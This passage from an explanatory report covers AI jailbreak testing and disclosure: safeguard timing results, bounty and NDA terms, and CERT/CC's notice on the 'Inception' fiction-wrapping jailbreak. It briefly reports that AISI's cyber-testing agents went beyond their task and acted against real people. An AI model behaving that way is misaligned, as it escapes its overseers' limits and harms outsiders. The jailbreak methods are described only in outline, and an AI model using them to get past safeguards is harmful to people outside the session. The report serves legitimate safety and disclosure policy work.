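Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that it counts only the testers' own work. The ten-minute attack in the first comparison used a public jailbreak that someone else had developed, while the experts had to invent one for the newer model. By then they had six more months of practice, so the rise from ten minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

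Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the science scores explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

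AISI has since published a result for GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI released before GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

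FAR.AI also tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's updates may have closed the gap that AISI found, or the gap may have remained and FAR.AI's fixed attacks couldn't find it. Retesting AISI's jailbreak on the updated system would show which explanation is right.

### Why a quick jailbreak may mean little

People often post screenshots of a new model producing something offensive within minutes of its release. Davies points out that this can happen even if the system card accurately describes strong safeguards, because companies protect some subjects much more heavily than others. On the model in the second comparison, an ordinary harmful request could succeed in ten minutes even though the biology safeguards held out for five hours.

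A quick jailbreak that gets help with a minor harm is about as likely when a company's biology safeguards are strong as when they are weak, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of those safeguards. If the company has published a list of specially protected subjects, readers can check whether a screenshot of a jailbreak concerns one of them. Without such a list, they may think a safeguard failed when there was none. They may also wrongly assume that a company with excellent biology safeguards is equally good at stopping fraud.

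Even a list of subjects may be too coarse. AISI found that models can refuse some malicious requests within a single category and answer others directly. A tester who tries five requests about one subject might choose the five that the safeguards cover best.

AISI's report doesn't name the models in its timing comparisons because it is meant to describe trends, not rank companies. Readers can learn that some recent models are far easier to jailbreak than others, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't find out which of them is easier. FAR.AI names the models, so its results are more useful to buyers and put more pressure on the companies that rank lowest.

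### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak would show

Suppose a company reports that outside testers spent 1,000 hours attacking a model and found no universal jailbreak. Further testing could still find universal jailbreaks at a fairly high rate.

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the probability that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000*r*). This probability is 5% when *r* is about 0.003, or three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. A higher rate would make finding none even less likely, so 0.003 is the 95% upper bound on the rate. At that rate, the expected time to find the first jailbreak is 1/*r*, or about 330 hours.

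The 1,000 hours therefore support the claim that similar testers would need at least about 330 hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak. That is about two months of full-time work for one person, or less than a week for a team of ten. The true figure could be much higher, and there might be no universal jailbreak to find. But the result doesn't rule out that a second team would have a 95% chance of finding one in another 1,000 hours. To support a claim of 10,000 hours by the same method, testers would need to work for about 30,000 hours without finding one.

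FAR.AI used the same reasoning to estimate the minimum cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If 1,000 random combinations of its techniques include no universal jailbreak, up to about three in every 1,000 combinations could still be universal. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 could still work. An attacker needs only one of these, though many would be minor variations on the same idea.

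The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Testers usually try the obvious ideas first, so the rate may fall as they run out of them. It may also rise as they learn how the system behaves, or jump when somebody publishes a new technique. The calculation gives only a sense of scale, and readers need to know several things about the test even for that.

- The testers' skill and tools. If real attackers work ten times as fast as the testers, the 330 hours become 33. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, so the same safeguard could be adequate against one group and weak against another.
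- The scope of the test. Readers need to know which harms and products it covered and how the testers divided their time. If they spent 900 of the 1,000 hours on biology and 100 on cyberattacks, the lower bound for cyberattacks is only about 33 hours.
- The model's version and settings. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 models and found that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast went with a fall of almost 45 percentage points in the success rate of multi-turn attacks. A customer who uses a different setting from the testers may get very different protection.
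- The treatment of the testers' accounts. If the company bans accounts that behave suspiciously, some of the 1,000 hours go on getting new ones. If it exempts the testers from bans, the test leaves out a safeguard that real attackers would face. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so a well-known jailbreaker may meet a stricter model than a newcomer does.
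- The definition of success. FAR.AI requires a technique to work on 75% of the requests in a field, and Anthropic's headline result concerned attacks that answered all eight test questions. A technique that reliably answers half of the questions would count as a failure in both tests, although it could be very useful to an attacker.

Results also depend on whether testers send single messages or hold long conversations. In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time, compared with 24.68% for attacks over several turns. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19% and 11.16%. A company could make its model look several times safer than it was by publishing only the single-message figures, even though those figures would be accurate.

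Companies and testers currently make these choices for themselves. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI's shared set of attacks is one attempt at a common test, but companies may train their safeguards against those specific attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the set periodically.

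### Which details should stay secret

Companies have a reasonable argument for withholding some of this information. An attacker who knows what a classifier looks for can write requests that it will miss, and one who knows what triggers a ban can stop just short of it. Secrecy makes attackers spend time on trial and error, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice them. Secrecy may matter most against people with little skill, who couldn't work out the details alone.

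Security engineers have traditionally distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how the system works. Only the key has to be secret, and its owner can easily replace it. A design that no outsider has examined may have flaws that its makers missed, and secret designs tend to leak eventually.

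The principle doesn't apply neatly to AI safeguards, and the case for secrecy is stronger for them than for ciphers, because a classifier has no key. Its protection depends on where it draws the line between harmful and harmless text. If attackers learn exactly where that line is, the company can't simply replace it, as it could a stolen password. It has to retrain the classifier and check that the new version doesn't block too many harmless requests.

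But hiding the details gives only partial protection. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, FAR.AI developed attacks on one set of safeguards and then used them on another set that it couldn't inspect. The attacks succeeded 33% of the time. The safeguards were FAR.AI's own approximations of commercial systems, so the rate for real products may differ.

The two arguments apply to different kinds of information. The case for secrecy is strong for working jailbreak prompts, the exact threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer, the behaviour that triggers a ban, and gaps the company hasn't yet fixed. These details would save an attacker a lot of work, and most readers have no use for them.

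The security argument for withholding information is much weaker for the facts that readers need to interpret a test, such as the hours spent, the testers' experience, the model version, the definition of success and the number of jailbreaks found. For example, knowing that ten experts spent 100 hours each on a model doesn't help anyone jailbreak it.

Whether to publish the list of specially protected harms is a harder question, because attackers could also use it to see which subjects are poorly protected. However, they can find this out by trying a few requests, and ten minutes was enough on the model Davies described. Keeping the list secret would therefore hinder attackers very little, and the public would be unable to interpret most reports of jailbreaks.

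The overall design of the safeguards falls somewhere in between. A company can reveal that it checks both requests and answers without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish this much. More detailed information can go to a smaller group, as FAR.AI does with its own findings. It removed operational details from the public report, sent the full version to the AI companies before publication, and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers.

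### Testers' access and independence

Outside testers often depend on the companies they are testing. Before a model's release, only the company can give them access, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both control what the public learns from this testing. After release, anyone can buy access, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies. A researcher who tests a model without permission may lose their account before finishing.

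Restrictions on publication can also mislead readers, even when every published report is accurate. Imagine that ten teams test a model and three find universal jailbreaks. If the company must approve publication and approves only the favourable results, the public will see seven tests that found nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to play down successful jailbreaks because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. A simple remedy would be for companies to state how many outside tests they arranged, including those whose results they haven't released.

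Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models before release for many of the leading developers and also publishes rankings of their products. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI's work for developers gives it knowledge that few outsiders have, but also a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its harsh results for Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI suggest that it is willing to criticise large companies, but they don't show whether it would be as hard on a regular client.

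AISI has the advantage of being a government body, and companies have given it information that they don't publish. But in August 2026 it reported that AI agents it was testing for cyberattack skills had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened the agents' internet access and set up real-time monitoring. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Few other organisations have comparable access, so others can't easily take over when AISI stops testing.

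Testers also need a company's staff to talk to them. They may need to ask which safeguards were active during a test, or whether a strange result came from a faulty setting. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can have such conversations (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

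The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

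The two accounts could overlap. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can apply a confidentiality policy more strictly to people whose views it dislikes. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing clear rules on what its staff may share.

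## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

Someone who finds a jailbreak but knows nobody at the company needs a public way to report it, and many AI companies don't have one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting any security flaw, not even an email address.

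### How 264 companies treat AI reports

The researchers took their sample from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched for policies on company websites, on platforms for bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules) and in the text files that many websites use to list a security contact. They found 168 documents, pulled out the passages about AI and sorted them by theme. To check consistency, two of the researchers separately sorted the same 100 passages. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

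Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided all 264 companies into three groups:

- 46 "proactive" companies tell people how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give detailed guidance. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
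- 115 "silent" companies accept security reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI. Of these, 49 use outside platforms such as HackerOne, where the submission form includes AI categories. A finder can file a report there but can't tell whether the company will accept it.
- 103 "restrictive" companies either have no channel (96) or refuse AI reports outright (7).

The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, more than the 48 that mention AI, so the counts are approximate.

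A company without an AI-specific policy may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no such policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The study could not include private programmes, and its evidence ends in August 2025.

Companies that mention AI flaws in their policies often do so to exclude jailbreaks. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. By comparison, 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that. Companies were more willing to accept reports of attacks on their users than reports of users misusing the model.

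### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google's explanation, as Piao and colleagues quote it, is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Traditional security work protects a customer's data and account from other people, so by that standard a person who jailbreaks their own chat hasn't broken into anything. The researchers make a similar comparison with spell-checkers, since nobody expects their makers to stop them from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. The comparison works well for a rude poem but badly for weapons, because the people at risk are outside the session and never agreed to the risk.

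Other companies point to practical problems. Meta excludes some AI reports because the behaviour can't be reproduced consistently. In 2024, OpenAI told users of the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them on a separate form.

Companies can run a bounty despite these problems. When OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March, it agreed to accept prompt injection attacks on users' AI agents that work at least 50% of the time. It could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for certain biological jailbreaks, so they evidently find those reports useful even when no complete fix exists.

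The number of reports is probably a stronger reason. Many people can get a chatbot to swear, and OpenAI lists rude language and information easily found with a search engine as examples of jailbreaks it won't pay for. AI has also made reports easier to write. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes a freeze on Google's bounty for open-source software and complaints from technology companies about a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. Those reports concern ordinary bugs, but a jailbreak programme open to everyone would face the same problem. Checking a claimed biological jailbreak also requires someone who knows whether the answers are correct.

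A company can keep the number manageable by limiting who may report or what counts. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic do both.

### The bounties for biological jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program both pay for universal jailbreaks and require finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The table gives Anthropic's terms as of May 2026 and OpenAI's as of July.

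| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | New universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge |
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants, at any time of year | Accepted applicants, at any time of year |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Grading | Internal rubric for detail and accuracy, at Anthropic's sole discretion | Fixed challenge, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion |
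| Confidentiality | NDA that covers even fixed jailbreaks, unless Anthropic consents | NDA |

Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of its most advanced model with the current classifiers in place, to use only for authorised red-teaming. Unlike ordinary users, they are allowed to ask for harmful answers. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to discuss the jailbreaks, the test questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants.

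OpenAI's programme began as a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made it permanent, doubled the top reward from $25,000 and extended it to GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. The company said it would tell its researchers about further changes in scope, so the public may not learn of them.

The original test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* was demanding because a single prompt had to get answers to all five biology questions, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. A technique that worked on each question 80% of the time, independently, would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five answers on one pass. It would usually miss the full reward on its first pass, even though an attacker with time to retry would find it very useful. OpenAI can make a smaller award in such cases, at its discretion.

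The published terms of both programmes cover only biological jailbreaks, so someone who finds a chemical weapons jailbreak today can't count on either company paying for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two bounties as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which was true of an earlier Anthropic bounty. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of classifiers that guarded against all four kinds of weapon, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

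Rewards for jailbreaks have risen quickly. Anthropic's 2024 programme paid up to $15,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. But rewards for software flaws are still higher. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top payout for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak, so someone who could find both would have a financial reason to look for software flaws instead. OpenAI also plans a security sprint with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

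### Reporting without joining a bounty

In January 2026 Anthropic had a public form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks, described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. When it introduced the form in 2025, it promised to contact people within seven days if their submission succeeded, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't sign the NDA, has nowhere to safely report a weapons jailbreak directly to developers.

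Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email, but two of its policies give different addresses. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a general user-safety address. The May 2026 rules for its public security bounty give an address for model problems. A finder could reasonably send the report to both.

The larger problem with these routes is that people who report a jailbreak don't know whether or when they will get a reply. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same, but both companies exclude jailbreaks from the policies that contain these commitments.

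The same gap affects safe harbour, a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test its system in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy. That policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, which is how people find jailbreaks, and the promise doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic might never sue a well-meaning jailbreaker, but the policy gives no written assurance of that. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of company policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't, though a clause helps a jailbreaker only if the policy covers jailbreaks.

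Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. The Effective Altruism Forum essay, written while the GPT-5.5 bounty was running, reports that OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and paid an average of $250 over the previous three months. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already robust, but few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been strict about what counted. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so the payouts don't show which explanation is right.

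### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

In July 2026, after Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic opened an unpaid HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without signing an NDA, and finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Finders can also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

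Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, and the timing fits their explanation. The US government's action gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well, and nothing similar had happened in biology.

Biological reports also justify tighter control over prompts and answers than cybersecurity reports do. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw, and the model's answer soon loses most of its value. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous stay dangerous for much longer. This difference is a much weaker reason to stop the finder from saying, a year after the jailbreak is fixed, that it existed.

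### Google, Meta and xAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. These companies want to hear about traditional problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts.

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that make its AI systems take harmful actions or leak a user's private information, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Google does not pay people for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

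For jailbreaks, Google relies on the reporting buttons in its products, on the grounds that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but receives no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. Another form lets users report illegal content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both collect complaints about a single answer, so someone with a technique that works on hundreds of questions would have nowhere to describe it.

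Meta's position is less clear. Piao and colleagues placed it among the nine companies with detailed guidance on AI reports. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, because a company can welcome reports of other AI flaws and still exclude jailbreaks.

xAI's bounty rules direct people with "model issues" to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. By Barton-Cooper's account, the email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated one.

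This is Barton-Cooper's account of a single email, in an article that argues for better reporting systems. xAI's staff may have read the email and fixed the problem without replying, or they may never have read it. If the account is right, no one at xAI had acknowledged the email by August 2026, about nine months later, and Barton-Cooper could not tell which had happened. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may keep some companies from answering such reports.

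### The dispute over confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep a new jailbreak secret until they have a fix. In its security bounty rules, Anthropic asks finders to agree on when to disclose, to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. OpenAI says that secrecy protects its users until it has a sufficient mitigation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument.

Some secrecy can be reasonable even after a fix, because a reworded jailbreak may still work, perhaps on another company's model. The test questions also need protection, because they show what a weapons expert would consider worth asking, and a company would have to replace them if they leaked.

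The critics object to how much the NDAs cover and how long they last. Anthropic can consent to publication, so a finder's silence isn't necessarily permanent, but the company has a commercial interest in the decision. Participants in its programme, however, agree that Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI, so a finder who thought OpenAI had taken six months to fix a serious jailbreak would have been barred from saying so.

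Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its flaws, especially when payment isn't certain. The traditional embargo in software security lasted only a few months, and people who found a flaw could privately warn others it affected.

Grading raises a similar problem, because Anthropic pays on a sliding scale according to a rubric that participants can't see. Someone who receives $5,000 can't tell whether the answers they obtained were inaccurate or the company underpaid them. Anthropic has some reason to withhold a full rubric for biological answers, since it might show attackers which details matter. But a company can publish general criteria without the answers, as Anthropic has already done for cyber jailbreaks with a draft severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an expert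 to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies, and an independent expert to hear appeals.

The NDAs also leave it unclear whether a finder can warn other companies. Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's biology programme submits a jailbreak and then finds it also works on GPT-5.6. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks people to report separately to every affected organisation and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws elsewhere. But the biology programme's terms forbid disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. The researcher could ask Anthropic for permission, but OpenAI's model would stay exposed while they waited. Telling OpenAI without permission might break the contract.

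Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed NDA would resolve most of this. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or been given reasonable time to do so. Finders could also notify governments and other affected companies. Even a general description may give a skilled attacker a useful hint, so the two sides would still have to agree on how general it should be. That seems manageable, since FAR.AI has published a redacted report.

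They also object to bounties that open for only a month or two, but this objection is weaker now that both companies' biology programmes run all year.

### What people do outside the programmes

Some skilled people refuse to take part. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the technology forum Hacker News were mostly critical, complaining that the NDA silences participants and that people whose submissions OpenAI rejects have no recourse. One wrote that the work was well within their interests but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are a poor sample of skilled jailbreakers, so they don't show how many have refused to take part.

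Others look for a personal contact. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew on the companies' safeguards teams to get attention for their findings, which a student who finds a jailbreak at home could not do.

Many jailbreakers post their findings on the social network X. This gets them credit immediately and puts pressure on the company to respond, but attackers can read the post too. The harm is small if the jailbreak produces insults, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider open publication unsafe if it produces weapons instructions.

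Finders can also keep a jailbreak to themselves. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from attackers but also prevents others from checking the claim. Unless the finder tells the developer privately, the weakness remains for someone else to discover.

People can legitimately earn money from jailbreaking by entering contests. In October 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest with a new focus on AI agents, offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest rewards attacks on targets its organisers choose, so it may not help someone who has found a different problem.

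A malicious finder could sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels may encourage such sales.

### The deadlines AI companies set for others

Anthropic and OpenAI also report flaws to other organisations, because their models can find bugs in other people's software. Each has published rules for this work, which are useful to compare with how the companies treat people who report jailbreaks to them.

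Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives software maintainers 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw that it reported to them before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported later, they will have 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or until they release a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic may add 14 days if the maintainers are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

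OpenAI is more lenient. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadlines, and the company normally publishes only with the vendor's consent. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI's models will probably find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix. But OpenAI reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

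| | When the company reports a software flaw to others | When someone reports a jailbreak to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes after 90 days, or 30 to 45 days for reports from January 2027 | Cyber: the finder can publish once the timing is agreed. Biology bounty: only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline, but may publish without consent if the vendor fails to act | Biology bounty: the finder signs an NDA |

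Both companies therefore keep a way to put pressure on a slow vendor, while participants in their biology bounties give that up. This is only partly unfair. When Anthropic publishes a flaw in a web server, the server's owners can install the patch or switch the server off. Users can do neither when someone publishes a Claude jailbreak, so if a company missed a fixed deadline for publishing a biological jailbreak, publication would mostly help attackers.

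However, AI companies could adopt Anthropic's rule on unresponsive vendors without publishing any dangerous details. If a vendor doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator. Under that rule, Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI would have reached a coordinator by mid-November.

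## A jailbreak notice sent to seven companies, and proposals for an independent coordinator

An outside coordinator can contact every company affected by a flaw, which a finder working alone may struggle to do. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In spring 2025 it tried the same process on two jailbreaks that worked on most major chatbots. It notified seven companies, waited several weeks and published notice VU#667211.

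According to the CERT Coordination Center's notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), David Kuszmar reported a jailbreak called "Inception", which hides a harmful request inside fiction. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which exploits the model's willingness to discuss how it would refuse. Inception affected eight products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI.

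Almost the same wording worked on every affected product, which CERT/CC took as a sign that many AI systems share a weakness. An attacker could use either jailbreak to get help with drugs, weapons, phishing emails or malware. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought the risk was greater because so many systems were vulnerable.

### Seven companies and one published statement

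| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication on 25 April | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

X had about a third as long to respond as the companies that CERT/CC notified first. Its entry names X, the social network, rather than Grok's developer, xAI, which had the same owner. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on the list of affected products. CERT/CC doesn't explain these differences. It may have thought notifying OpenAI was enough because Copilot relied on OpenAI's models, but Microsoft could have had its own safeguards to fix.

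The example DeepSeek received apparently contained text that looked like the model's internal parameters and system prompt. In its statement, DeepSeek concluded that the model had made this text up, so no real information had leaked. It therefore classed the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

This probably explains why the notice lists DeepSeek among the products that Inception affects but gives the company's status as "Not Affected". DeepSeek didn't deny that the jailbreak worked. In an ordinary software notice, "not affected" means that customers have nothing to fix, but here it seems to mean that the company doesn't consider a jailbreak to be a vulnerability.

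The confusion is worse in the machine-readable version of the notice, which security teams can feed into their own software. The CERT Coordination Center explains in the file that this format supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected". The status fields therefore list only DeepSeek, as not affected, and omit the other six companies, whose status is "Unknown". The file's written summary names the affected chatbots, but a hospital whose software read only the status fields would find no warning about any of them. The file also contains no CVE number, only CERT/CC's own number.

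The notice also contradicts itself about the companies' replies. Under the heading "Solution", CERT/CC reports that some of the affected companies sent statements and changed their products to stop the jailbreak. But in the entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X, it says it has not received a statement. DeepSeek promised future improvements but didn't describe any particular change.

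Both sentences could be roughly true if some companies replied informally without submitting a statement for publication, or told the finders but not CERT/CC about a fix. But readers can't tell which companies changed their products, when, or whether anyone retested the jailbreaks afterwards. DeepSeek acknowledged the report within 21 days. The notice doesn't include enough information to calculate the time to acknowledgement for the other six companies, or the time to fix for any of the seven.

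CERT/CC last revised the notice on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it, so a company that fixed the problem in May would still be listed as "Unknown".

### Kuszmar's claim that Inception still works

Kuszmar returned to the subject in July 2026 with *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The article describes several jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major language models, and calls for companies to slow deployment, be more transparent and support large-scale safety research before building these models further into society.

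The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that a researcher found seven kinds of jailbreak, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher told Anthropic about both, and the company marked them "resolved". According to the article, the researcher tried Inception on Claude again a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, and the same prompts still worked. The researcher also complains that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about such problems. The article links to *IEEE Spectrum* and refers to Inception by name, so the researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar.

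If Anthropic did mark Inception as resolved, it had responded to the finder in some form, even though CERT/CC's notice has no statement from the company. That would fit the idea that the companies replied privately. A private reply does little for anyone else, since customers couldn't learn that Anthropic considered the matter closed or check that it was.

Kuszmar ran the retest, and nobody else appears to have published an attempt to repeat it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the claim publicly. The claim is plausible, because Anthropic released several generations of Claude between the notice and the retest, and any of them could have undone an earlier fix.

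Even if Kuszmar is right about the result, it could have several causes. Anthropic may never have fixed Inception, or it may have fixed it in its 2025 models and lost the fix in a later release. It may have reduced the success rate without reaching zero, so a persistent tester would still sometimes succeed. Or "resolved" may have meant only that staff had finished with the report, perhaps because they agreed with CERT/CC that the severity was low.

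To tell these apart, an independent tester would need Kuszmar's original prompts, the version of Claude involved and the number of attempts. They would also need to know what the answers contained, because Anthropic protects some subjects much more heavily than others. The reported jailbreaks produced answers about both petrol bombs and enriching uranium, but an answer about petrol bombs would be a less serious failure than usable help with enrichment. CERT/CC would be well placed to run this test if it kept the material from 2025, and it could test the other companies' models at the same time. However, it has no published programme for retesting jailbreaks after a notice.

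### Proposals for a larger role

In March 2025, the month CERT/CC sent its first notices, more than 30 AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a broader reporting system. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre as calling the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people, for example, kept flaws secret because they feared a ban or prosecution. The group wanted AI companies to support a scheme that gave outsiders permission to test models and a way to disclose flaws publicly.

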